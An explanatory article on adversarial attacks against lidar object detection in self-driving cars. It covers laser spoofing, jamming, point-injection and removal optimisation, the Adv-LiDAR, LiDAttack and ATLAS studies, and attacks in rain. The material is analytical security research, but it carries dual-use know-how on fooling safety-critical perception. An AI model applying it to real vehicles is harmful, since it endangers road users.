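# Adversarial attacks on lidar recognition in autonomous vehicles, and what safety assurance requires

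## How lidar recognition works and what an attacker can change

Lidar is a sensor that fires laser pulses and computes distance from the time their reflections take to return. Many self-driving cars use it, together with cameras and radar, to find vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. An onboard computer collects the measurements into a three-dimensional set of points, and a neural network picks out the objects among them. An adversarial attack on lidar recognition deliberately tries to make this process go wrong, so that the car reacts to an object that does not exist or fails to react to a real one. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) lists attacks of this kind dating back to 2015. Since then researchers have tried lasers, radio interference, mirrors and specially shaped objects.

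Lidar is now common on public roads. Sina's *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* (2026) reports that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless taxis, was operating in 15 cities in November 2026 and selling more than 500,000 rides a week. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its newest system. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai (2025) named the robotaxi firms Pony.ai and Motional and the delivery firm JD Logistics among its lidar customers. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* reports that Pony.ai has since announced services in London and Manchester. Ordinary cars carry lidar too, mostly for driver assistance. Hesai (2026) shipped 60 percent more lidars for driver assistance in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. ITHome's *禾赛科技 2026 财年第三季度归母净利润 8079 万元，同比增长 13.7%* (2026) reports that Hesai delivered 729,673 lidars of all kinds in the third quarter,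 and cites an estimate by the market research firm Yole Group that Hesai held 62 percent of the robotaxi lidar market in 2025. With so few suppliers, a weakness in one company's design could affect several fleets at once.

### From a pulse to a distance

Suppose that an automated car is driving towards a car parked 40 metres ahead. Its lidar fires a pulse that lasts a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The light scatters off the rear of the parked car, and a small part of it reaches the lidar's receiver about 267 nanoseconds after the pulse left. The distance follows from

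d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. The division by two is there because the light covers the distance twice. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an error of 1 nanosecond in t moves the measured point by about 15 centimetres. An error of 100 nanoseconds moves it by 15 metres, which would put the parked car at 25 or 55 metres.

Lidar receivers usually time an echo with three components, which Guo (2025) describes in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*. A photodetector turns incoming light into a voltage, a comparator checks whether the voltage has crossed a threshold, and a timer records when it does. Flickering sunlight sets off the timer if the threshold is too low, and faint echoes go unrecorded if it is too high. Guo sets the threshold at five times the standard deviation of the background noise, which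 keeps the chance of a false trigger below 3 in 10 million for each comparison. Over a listening window of 4 microseconds, long enough for an echo from 600 metres away, the resulting reading is correct 99.977 percent of the time, even for an echo so weak that the receiver catches it only half the time.

Those odds assume that the competing light fluctuates at random, as sunlight does, so they don't apply to a pulse fired on purpose. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that a conventional pulsed lidar registers any sufficiently strong light within the listening window as a genuine echo.

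The attacker also has an advantage in brightness. In Guo's model the power of a real echo varies as

ρ × cos θ × e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, α stands for losses in the air and R is the distance. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the echo at best, and dark paint or a slanted panel weakens it further. A laser aimed straight at the receiver loses nothing to scattering off a target, so its light can easily arrive stronger than the echo from the parked car.

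A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar sends out a continuous beam whose frequency keeps changing, instead of pulses, and calculates distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing and returning light. According to Guo, sunlight and stray light from other devices do not disturb it. Nonaka and colleagues say that its cost has limited its use in cars, where pulsed lidar is still the most common kind.

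### From distances to a point cloud

Each pulse gives one distance in one direction. The lidar repeats this over a range of horizontal and vertical angles, and the results of one scan form a point cloud. The lidar's scanning mechanism determines the angles, and only the distance depends on the incoming light. False light can therefore move a point nearer or farther along its beam but not sideways, and Sato and colleagues include this restriction in their model of laser attacks.

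The oldest way to scan is to spin the lasers and detectors around a vertical axis, which gives a view in all directions. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, a 2020 review, described this as the most popular design on cars at the time, but called the rotating assembly bulky and fragile under vibration. Solid-state designs eliminate most or all of the moving parts. Some steer the beam with a tiny mirror on a chip, called a MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical system) mirror. Optical phased arrays steer it with no moving parts. Flash lidars light up the whole field of view at once, as a camera flash does, but have a shorter range because the laser's power is spread thinly. The term "solid-state" is used loosely, and Guo applies it to MEMS lidars although their mirrors move. The scanning method matters for laser attacks because a spinning lidar measures any given direction for only an instant in each turn,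 so the attacker has to hit that instant or keep firing throughout.

Distant objects receive very few points. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (2020) gives the angular spacing of an older spinning lidar with 64 beams as 0.08 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. At 40 metres that puts neighbouring points about 6 centimetres apart across and 28 centimetres apart up and down. By simple geometry, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would then receive:

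| Distance to the car | Approximate number of points |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 2,800 |
| 40 m | 170 |
| 80 m | 43 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that every pulse produces a usable echo. Newer lidars pack their beams more densely, but for any fixed angular spacing the number of points still falls with the square of the distance. An attacker who wants to fake or erase a car therefore has far fewer points to add or remove when the car is far away.

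Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, describe point clouds as noisy, incomplete, uneven in density and unordered. They also note that a pulse that never returns counts as the absence of an object, whether the cause is open road, a transparent surface or a material that absorbed the light. Many lidars also discard readings below a minimum distance, because very short flight times are hard to measure accurately. A false reading below this limit therefore removes the point from the cloud.

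When several lidars operate in the same street, one may pick up another's pulses. Manufacturers have introduced two features to limit this interference. One is timing randomisation, which makes the intervals between a lidar's firings irregular. The lidar measures each echo from the actual moment of firing, so its own readings stay correct, while pulses arriving from elsewhere at regular intervals appear at scattered distances. Sato and colleagues measured the firing intervals of five models and found that the standard deviation, converted into distance, ranged from 1.5 metres for one model to about 110 metres for another.

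Pulse fingerprinting lets a lidar tell reflections of its own pulses from other light. In a version described by Nonaka and colleagues, the lidar sends a pair of pulses for each measurement and varies the gap between them, for instance from 300 nanoseconds in one measurement to 480 in the next. The receiver accepts an echo only if its gap matches the expected one within a set tolerance. Fingerprinting also hinders deliberate attacks, although researchers have found ways past fingerprints that rely on timing alone.

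### From points to a braking decision

The detector is the software that turns a point cloud into labelled boxes around objects. In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) sort the common designs by how they group the points. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small cells and summarise the points in each one, for example by average height and density. Bird's-eye-view detectors flatten the cloud into a map seen from above, which lets them use networks developed for images. Point-based detectors use the raw coordinates. Grouping points saves computing time but loses some detail.

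Whatever its design, the detector outputs boxes, each with a position, a size, a category such as "car" and a confidence score. A later processing step keeps the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold and drops the others. If the detector normally gives the car parked at 40 metres a score of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, an attacker can get the car's box dropped by lowering its score to 0.45, without making every point on the car disappear.

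A detector that can recognize a car from very few points will find distant cars earlier, but it will also be easier to fool with false points. Sato and colleagues saw this in two versions of PointPillars, a widely used detector, which still reported a car when only ten of its points remained. These versions were trained on different datasets from the less sensitive ones.

Most advanced systems also use sensor fusion, which combines lidar with cameras, radar or other sensors. They may merge the raw data, merge intermediate results from each network, or compare the finished boxes. Some search the point cloud only where the camera image suggests an object, so an error in the image can keep the software from examining the right lidar points.

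Tracking software then links boxes from successive scans into one object and estimates its speed and direction. Prediction software estimates where the object will go, planning software chooses a path and speed, and control software operates the brakes and steering. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks to see how an error passes through these stages. Tracking may filter out a false box that appears in a single scan, but when an attack succeeds only in some scans, it may also fill the gaps and make an intermittent error steady.

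Zhang and colleagues give the example of a false vehicle that appears in front of the car. It has to appear very close to provoke hard braking directly, and they consider false objects within 5 metres difficult to produce against modern lidars and robust detectors. They think a moving false vehicle at medium distance is more feasible. The tracker follows it over several scans, the prediction software extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Their analysis assumes separate modules like these and excludes end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, so it does not establish how errors spread in end-to-end systems.

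How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres a second. At ten scans a second, it travels 1.4 metres if the system misses the parked car in one scan. If the system misses it for two seconds, the car travels 28 of the 40 metres.

### What an attacker can change and what an attacker knows

An attacker can interfere with the light that reaches the sensor. Jamming floods the receiver with strong light and degrades the measurements. Spoofing sends false signals so that the sensor reports false measurements. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes jamming as simple to carry out but usually easy to notice, because the density of the point cloud changes abruptly. Spoofing is harder to notice, but it is also harder to carry out because the attacker must keep the beam on the sensor, even when the target is moving.

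An attacker's control over a laser attack depends on timing. In a synchronised attack, the attacker times false pulses to the lidar's firing and can place false points at chosen positions. Without synchronisation, the attacker cannot choose the distances at which false points appear, but the points may still destroy the shape of a real object. The 2015 attack sent the lidar's own pulses back to it. Relaying can only delay a pulse, so the false object could not appear closer than the attacker's device.

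An attacker can also target the sensor's electronics, without using false light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) examines electromagnetic interference with the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam.

Other attackers alter the scene instead of interfering with the sensor. An adversarial object is a physical object whose shape, material or position is chosen to cause a recognition error. The lidar may measure its surface accurately, but the detector still produces the wrong result from those points. Mirrors corrupt the measurement itself by redirecting the beams. The attacks in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) use flat mirrors to make objects appear or disappear without a transmitter.

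Finally, someone may change the data after the measurement. Researchers routinely edit the points in a recorded scan and run a detector on the result. Guesmi and Shafique call this a digital attack, in contrast to a physical one, which acts on the world the sensor measures. A digital attack shows how sensitive the detector is to certain changes, but not whether anyone could make those changes on a road. That often depends on physical limits, such as the movement of points along their beams. To alter data in a working car, an attacker would need access to its systems, for instance through malicious software inside the lidar, which *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* investigates.

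Studies also differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's structure and internal parameters and can calculate which changes will degrade its performance most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that an attack on it also works on the real detector. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the detector.

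Sato and colleagues apply the same terms to knowledge of the lidar's firing pattern, calling synchronised attacks white-box and unsynchronised ones black-box. An attack can therefore be white-box towards the sensor and black-box towards the neural network, and a study that gives only one label omits what the attacker must know about the other component. Attacks can also depend on knowledge of the surroundings. To hide a parked car, for example, an attacker has to know roughly where it stands and from which direction the automated car will approach.

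### How researchers count success

An injection attack makes the system perceive an object that does not exist, and a removal attack makes it miss a real one. Guesmi and Shafique add two outcomes, in which the system puts a real object in the wrong place or gives it the wrong label.

To decide whether a detector has found an object, researchers compare its box with the correct one. The usual measure of box overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

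IoU = volume shared by both boxes / total volume covered by the two boxes together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Guesmi and Shafique describe a common rule that counts a detection only if both its overlap and its confidence score exceed set thresholds. Sato and colleagues instead call an injection successful if any detected box overlaps the false object's location, however slightly, and a removal successful only if no detected box overlaps the real object.

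The choice of rule affects whether an attack counts as successful. Suppose an attack shifts the detected box around the parked car 2 metres lengthwise from the true box, and both boxes are 4 metres long and otherwise identical. They share 2 metres of length and together cover 6, which gives an IoU of one third. The removal attack succeeds if the required overlap is one half, but fails under the rule of Sato and colleagues, which still counts the car as detected. Whether a 2-metre error is acceptable for a driving system depends on the direction of the shift and the speed of the autonomous vehicle.

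The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error. It means little without the error rate when there is no attack. If a detector misses 20 of 100 distant cars normally and 50 of the same 100 during an attack, a reported success rate of 50 percent overstates the attack's effect, because the attack added only 30 misses. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. One study may count single scans and another whole drives, and an error in half of all scans need not lead to a dangerous manoeuvre in half of all drives.

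### Three reasons why a parked car goes undetected

In each case below, the detector draws no box around the car at 40 metres, so the planning software receives no detection that would make it brake.

In a random failure, something has broken. For example, one of the lidar's lasers may have burned out, so the beams that should have hit the parked car no longer fire. Engineers can estimate how often such a part fails by testing many copies, and they can add monitoring or a spare.

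In a case of inadequate performance, every part works as designed but the result is still not good enough. For example, the parked car may be black and stand at an angle in heavy rain, so few pulses return and the confidence score stays below the threshold. The failure is likely to recur in similar conditions. The developer can improve the system or narrow its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

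An attacker chooses the time and place of an attack, and the lidar may be intact and the weather clear when it happens. Driving experience is much weaker evidence about this risk than about broken parts or bad weather. SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, a fleet encounters many worn components and rainstorms, but nobody knows on how many of those miles someone tried to fool the lidar. If hardly anyone did, the mileage is little evidence of what would happen if more people tried.

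Engineers handle the three risks under separate standards, with different methods. A developer then has to combine the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

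## Attacks computed on recorded lidar data

Researchers can run a digital attack without a laser or a car, so they can repeat it on thousands of recorded scans and many detectors, far more than anyone could test on a road. However, they have to decide which changes to the scans an attacker could really make, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

### Posing an attack as an optimisation problem

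A developer trains a detector by adjusting its internal parameters until a number called the loss becomes small. The loss measures how far the detector's boxes are from the correct ones. An attacker can reverse the procedure by leaving the parameters alone and changing the points so that the loss grows. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, write the task for shifted points as

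maximise L(f(P′), G), where P′ = {pᵢ + δᵢ} and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point i

Here pᵢ is the position of a point in the recorded scan, δᵢ is its shift, f is the detector, G is the set of correct boxes and L is the loss. The limit ε restricts how far the attacker can move each point, for example to 2 centimetres. An attacker who deletes or adds points solves a similar problem, with a limit on the number of points. To hide a particular car, the attacker lowers the confidence score of that car's box. To create a false car, the attacker picks an empty place on the road and raises the score there.

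Gradient methods calculate, for each point, the direction in which a small shift changes the loss fastest, and how fast it changes. The attacker moves all the points a small step, recalculates the gradient, and pulls back any point that has gone beyond the budget. The gradient also shows which points affect the loss most. In a removal attack, the attacker deletes those points first, and in an injection attack, the attacker places new points near them.

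Suppose the car parked at 40 metres has 170 points and its box has a score of 0.8, and that shifting any one point by 1 centimetre in its most harmful direction lowers the score by 0.001. Shifting one point by 2 centimetres then lowers the score by only about 0.002. Shifting all 170 points by 2 centimetres lowers it by about 170 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.34, to 0.46, which is below the threshold of 0.5. A person comparing the two point clouds would hardly see a difference.

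A black-box attacker cannot calculate gradients, so *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random groups of a few points close to the target car, keeps the groups that lower the car's detection score most, recombines them and adds random variation. A second procedure, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse group so that the search does not stop at the first mediocre solution. Once the detector no longer finds the car, the algorithm also selects for groups whose points lie close to the car and to each other. Before each trial, a simulated lidar scans a solid shape built from the points, so the detector receives only points that such a shape could produce. The paper reports success rates of up to 90 percent on three detectors, with added shapes smaller than 0.1 percent of the car's volume. The search needs thousands of trials,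 so in practice the attacker would need a copy of the detector or a good substitute.

Gkillas and colleagues treat white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk and black-box attacks as the more realistic case. The gap between the two can be very large. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran LiDAttack and several white-box attacks against four detectors. They measured the fall in average precision, a score that combines the share of real objects found with the share of reported boxes that are correct. For cars in nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, average precision fell by the following percentages of its normal value:

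| Detector | Points shifted | Points added | Points deleted | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 | −0.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 | 0.0 |

Shifting points in Waymo data reduced CenterPoint's average precision for cars by 91 percent. The upper two detectors divide space into small cells and depend on fine detail, which small shifts destroy. The lower two group points into vertical columns, which hides small shifts but makes a few added points more disruptive. A detector's resistance to one kind of change is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

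Chandorkar and colleagues conclude from the last column that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. Testing one attack algorithm cannot establish that, and the result is hard to reconcile with the 90 percent that LiDAttack's developers report. The two studies measure different things, but an attack that hid most of the cars in a dataset would also lower average precision. The attack's strength probably depends on the budget and on how the researchers apply it. Two black-box attacks described below, which replay or imitate the appearance of real cars, did much better.

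### Why free movement of points exaggerates the danger

The shifts in the white-box attacks would be very hard to produce on a road. A false pulse can move a point only along its beam, but the optimisation also moves points sideways and up or down. Even along the beam, a shift of 2 centimetres changes the echo's arrival time by only 0.13 nanoseconds. The attacker would need this precision for each of the 170 points on the parked car, and would also have to suppress the real echoes or make the false pulses arrive before them.

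Added points are also constrained, because a lidar pulse normally gives one distance. A false point in front of a wall therefore usually replaces the point on the wall. Software that only adds points to a file can leave both in place, so the detector receives data in which the wall is visible through a false car.

The attacker also has to know the scan in advance. An attack optimised for one recorded scan fits that scan exactly, but a tenth of a second later the car has moved and every beam hits a slightly different spot. Attacks that still work on later scans, or on scans from other streets, are therefore much stronger evidence than attacks that work only on the original scan.

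These experiments may also understate the danger, because a gradient search can get stuck before it finds the strongest attack. This search failure occurred in the first well-known attempt to compute an attack within the limits of a real laser.

### Adv-LiDAR and the attack that needed no model

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make a false obstacle appear a few metres in front of an automated car. Their target was the lidar software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They first inserted false points from laser experiments into recorded scans without any optimisation, trying the original patterns, 100 different angles around the car and 100 random shapes. Apollo reported no false obstacle in any trial.

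They then built Adv-LiDAR, an optimisation limited to what their laser could do. It used at most 60 false points, the number they could place reliably, and kept them within a narrow horizontal angle. It could move the points only as a group, by rotating them around the lidar, moving them nearer or farther, and stretching or compressing the group's height.

Apollo's software flattened the point cloud into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and described each cell by features such as the number of points and their average and maximum height. A network then estimated, for each cell, the probability that it belonged to an obstacle and a confidence that the detection was correct. Cao and colleagues minimised the sum of

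(1 − confidence × obstacle probability) × weight

over the cells, with the largest weights around the place where the false obstacle should appear. The sum falls when both estimates rise there.

Ordinary gradient descent often failed. The loss had many small bumps that trapped short steps, and on a larger scale it was so flat that it gave little guidance. Starting the search from many different rotations and distances raised the average success rate from 18.9 to 43.3 percent, and with 60 points the rate reached about 75 percent.

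A real car a few metres ahead can return a thousand points or more. Sixty false points were enough partly because Apollo lost much of the height information when it flattened the cloud, so it included points from the ground in the false obstacle. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle with 283 points; the other 263 were real reflections from the road.

The false points also remained effective despite some movement. When Cao and colleagues inserted successful groups of 60 false points into the next 15 scans, covering about 1.5 seconds, the success rate stayed above 75 percent on average. But the evaluation covered only one version of Apollo, and all 300 scans came from a single 30-second recording in Sunnyvale, California. The attacker also had full access to Apollo's model.

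In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made the car plan a stop from 43 kilometres an hour within a second. The simulator had no physics engine, so the car did exactly what the software planned. That stop requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. The experiment still shows that the later stages of Apollo's software did not reject the false obstacle and changed the driving decision in response. In a second simulation, a car waiting at a red light stayed stopped after the light turned green.

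Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such an attack would also work on other detectors. They used a white-box attack to compute 20 groups of points that fooled a later version of Apollo, then tried them on PointPillars and on PointRCNN, which works on the raw points. None of the 20 fooled either detector.

The same researchers then looked for a weakness that all three detectors shared. A detector has to recognise distant cars, which return few points, and cars half hidden behind others, which may return only a few dozen. Such sparse patterns are plausible only when the car is far away or something blocks the view. A car 6 metres ahead with nothing in front of it should return about 2,000 points. Sun and colleagues found that none of the detectors checked whether distance or an obstruction could explain a sparse pattern,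 so they also detected a car on an open road from a pattern normal for a hidden one.

This made it possible to attack a detector without knowing its parameters. The researchers took a three-dimensional model of a car, calculated which of its points a lidar would detect with various obstructions in the way, and moved the resulting patterns to 5 to 8 metres in front of the automated car. In tests with about 15,000 point cloud samples from KITTI, another public driving dataset, 60 points gave success rates of around 80 percent on all three designs. The success rates are similar to Adv-LiDAR's, but these results are more worrying because the attack worked on different detectors and thousands of scenes. The researchers had measured how many points their laser could place, but in these tests they used software to insert the points into the recordings.

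### ATLAS: nine newer detectors under the same attacks

Most studies after 2020 kept testing the same early detectors. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to test newer ones. The benchmark uses 195 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long and recorded on real roads. It has 12 versions of these sequences, six with injection attacks and six with removal attacks, totalling more than 460,000 point clouds. The simulated attacker knows nothing about the detector and does not optimise against it.

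For an injection attack, the software takes the recorded points of a real vehicle and places them in another scene, usually as a false car 15 to 20 metres ahead. It then deletes the real points that the false car would hide from the lidar. The false car has 100 to 200 points in the easy setting, 300 to 500 in the medium one and 500 to 1,000 in the hard one. By the simple geometry of the previous section, a real car at that distance would return roughly 700 to 1,200 points to a 64-beam lidar, so the hard setting comes close to a complete car.

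The false car either keeps a constant distance from the automated car, as if an attacker were driving alongside, or stays at a fixed position on the road, like a parked car. In the second case, it is 15 to 20 metres ahead only at the end of the attack. If the automated car drives at 50 kilometres an hour, the false car first appears about 60 metres away.

To simulate a removal attack, the software chooses a real vehicle and deletes 90 to 100 percent of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around it. That percentage comes from laser experiments on moving vehicles. The simulated attack does not work in every scan, and its chance of working depends on the distance to the target.

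Attacks last 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds, and alternate with clean periods of the same length. The researchers chose this length partly because some newer detectors combine many successive scans, and one combines 32. Four of the nine detectors use several scans. Of the other five, LoGoNet also uses camera images, and PHiM processes each scan in sectors as the data arrive.

The next table shows the main results. Clean accuracy is mean average precision (average precision averaged over the object categories) on unaltered data, on a scale from 0 to 100. The injection column gives results for the hard setting with the false car at a fixed position.

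| Detector | Scans used | Clean accuracy | Injection success | Removal success, 20° | Removal success, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet | 1, plus cameras | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
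| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The near-total success of the 20-degree removal attack follows almost directly from the set-up. At that width the simulation deletes every point in the sector, which is 14 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres. A detector cannot find a car there unless it uses data from earlier scans. Zhang and colleagues also count only the scans in which the simulated attack worked. A rate of 1.00 therefore means that the detector misses the car whenever the laser succeeds, but it does not measure how often the laser would succeed. The 60-degree attack is a better test of the detectors because a tenth of the points survive, which would leave about 17 of 170 for the car parked at 40 metres.

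For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the false car boxes had confidence scores above 0.7. A developer therefore could not filter them out by raising the threshold slightly without losing many real cars.

### Average accuracy hides the attack

An attack can succeed often while barely changing a detector's accuracy, the usual measure of quality. MSF-8f's accuracy was 74.4 on clean data and 74.1 during the hard fixed-position attack, a difference a developer might take for noise. The detector reported the false car in 54 percent of the attempts.

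The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose that 1,000 scans contain 20 real objects each, or 20,000 in total, and that half of the scans also contain one false car. At a success rate of 0.54, the attack adds 270 false boxes, little more than 1 percent of the number of real objects. Mean average precision also includes pedestrians and cyclists, whose scores the false cars barely affect. PTT's accuracy was slightly higher in the easy injection setting (75.0) than on clean data (74.9).

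Average accuracy gives every bounding box equal weight, although some errors affect driving more than others. A false car in the lane ahead may cause hard braking, while a missed car in a distant car park may have no effect. A developer who checks only average accuracy would conclude that MSF-8f had withstood the attack.

### Why better detectors accept more false cars

Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors by their resistance to removal attacks and to injection attacks, and found that the two rankings were nearly opposite (R² = 0.87). Detectors with higher clean accuracy tended to resist removal better and injection worse. This may be because they need fewer points to recognise a car, which helps them detect a real car when a laser has erased most of it but also makes them easier to fool with injected points.

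In the table, a detector's vulnerability seems to depend more on whether it combines several scans than on how accurate it is. The four detectors that combine scans have injection success rates of 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for the other five. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f but much harder to fool with a false parked car. In a direct comparison between CenterPoint and its four-scan version, injection success rises from 0.32 to 0.45 and removal success falls from 0.77 to 0.59. A false car that stays in one place adds points at the same position in every scan, just as a real parked car does.

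Accuracy seems to have a separate effect. When the false car keeps a constant distance, attack success in the hard setting rises from 0.10 for CenterPoint to 0.28 for DSVT, although both use a single scan. Nine detectors are too few to separate the two effects, especially since MSF and PTT take their first proposals from CenterPoint-4f and so may share its weaknesses.

Detectors that use several scans still depend mostly on the latest one. In the 40-degree removal test, CenterPoint-4f missed the target car about 47 percent of the time when only the current scan was attacked, and about 90 percent when all four were. The rate fell to about 15 percent as soon as the current scan was clean again, even though the other three still lacked the removed points. Using earlier scans helped the detector recover quickly, but it still missed the car most of the time during a sustained attack.

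Zhang and colleagues suspect that the weakness to injection comes from a common training method called ground-truth sampling. Developers copy labelled cars from one scan and paste them into others to give the detector more examples. The pasted cars often ignore the physics of a lidar scan. A car may appear behind a wall that should have hidden it, or real points may remain where the car should have blocked the beams. Training still rewards the detector for reporting these cars. Pasting them in is very close to an injection attack, so the detector learns to report the fake cars that an attacker injects.

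The alternative explanation is that memory carries an error from one scan to the next. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers added a memory module to PHiM. The module predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects, compares the prediction with the current data and suppresses doubtful points before the detector predicts bounding boxes. It works across sectors of a single scan, so errors cannot build up from one scan to the next.

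With the module, PHiM's clean accuracy rose from 49.0 to 54.3. (Both versions were trained on a twentieth of the data, so their accuracy is lower than in the table.) Removal attacks became less successful at all six widths. At 60 degrees, for example, their success rate fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Injection attacks became more successful in five of six settings, and their success rate rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points across all six. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors carried through time cannot explain this increase, which makes the training method the likelier cause.

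Ground-truth sampling is a plausible cause of the detector's vulnerability to injection, but the argument is indirect. The module made the detector more accurate in general, so it may also have made the detector more sensitive to weak evidence, whatever the training method. Nobody has retrained the same detector without the pasted cars, which would be the obvious test. If injection success then fell sharply while accuracy on real cars stayed about the same, developers would have a simple remedy.

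### How far the ATLAS figures carry

ATLAS respects more physical limits than attacks that move points freely, but it still assumes a capable attacker. The simulated laser places hundreds of points in the shape of a car, with suitable brightness, and keeps doing so for 3.2 seconds. That requires a synchronised attack, which timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting make much harder. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real attack hardware to future work, and until then the ranking of the detectors holds only for simulated signals. However, an attacker who optimised the points against a particular detector might do better than these recorded shapes.

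ATLAS's strict criterion for success also makes removal look more successful, and injection less successful, than they would if judged by their effect on driving. A real or false car counts as detected only if the overlap (IoU) between its box and the detector's is at least 0.7. Two otherwise identical boxes 4 metres long fall below that value if one is shifted lengthwise by 71 centimetres. In a removal test, a car detected 75 centimetres from its true position therefore counts as hidden, although the driving system would probably still brake for it. In an injection test, a false car reported 75 centimetres from the intended place counts as a failed attack, although the driving system might brake for that too. The difference could be considerable for removal, because a detector left with only a few of the car's points will often place the box badly.

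The removal rate counts every targeted car for which no box reaches the required overlap, including cars the detector would have missed without an attack. The 15 percent that CenterPoint-4f missed just after the attack may include lingering effects as well as these ordinary misses. If they were all ordinary misses, the attack would account for about 75 percentage points of the 90 percent removal rate at its peak. Injection figures need much less correction because a detector rarely reports a car at a randomly chosen empty spot.

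Chandorkar and colleagues tried to keep ordinary misses from affecting their success rates. They excluded objects that the detector had missed on clean data, and they also counted an attack as successful when it pushed the confidence of a correct detection below 0.15. On the Waymo data, the resulting rate differed from the standard rate by at most 0.02. Ordinary misses could still matter, because the first change lowers the success rate and the second raises it, so the two may partly cancel out.

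ATLAS tests only detectors, not the software that tracks objects from scan to scan. A success rate of 0.54 per scan could come from a false car that flickers in and out or from one that stays for 17 scans in a row, and tracking software would handle these cases differently.

### Attacks in rain

All of these studies leave out the effect of weather on the attack. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, argue that rain helps the attacker. Raindrops scatter and absorb the light, so real objects return fewer points, and a false car needs fewer points to look normal. In their model, the strength of an echo falls with the factor

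e^(−0.02 × R^0.6 × z)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and z is the distance in metres. At 20 metres, light rain of 5 millimetres an hour leaves about 35 percent of the echo, and heavy rain of 30 millimetres leaves about 5 percent. Rain also weakens the lidar pulses that a synchronised attacker has to receive, so the attacker must come closer.

The researchers simulated false cars 10 to 24 metres ahead, using a 16-beam and a 64-beam lidar. A genetic algorithm searched for the smallest group of points that made PointPillars report a car, and it never needed more than 20 points. On the 64-beam lidar, the attack succeeded every time in all conditions when success required only 10 percent overlap.

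These results give only limited support to the claim that rain helps the attack. Under the lenient criterion, the attack with 20 points already succeeded every time in clear weather, so rain could not raise that rate. In rain, the attack needed fewer points only beyond 20 metres, where two were sometimes enough. At that distance, heavy rain also cut the attack's success rate on the 16-beam lidar from 100 to 20 percent. The detection rate for real cars also fell to 20 percent, because some returned no points.

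The percentages in the study change in steps of 20, which suggests about five car positions for each combination of rain, lidar and distance. One different outcome would therefore change a rate by 20 percentage points. The simulation leaves out wet roads, which reflect the beams away from the lidar. In recordings that Capraru and colleagues describe, heavy rain removed more than 90 percent of the ground points beyond 12 metres. Losing these points could greatly affect attacks like Adv-LiDAR, in which reflections from the road supplied most of the points in the false obstacle.

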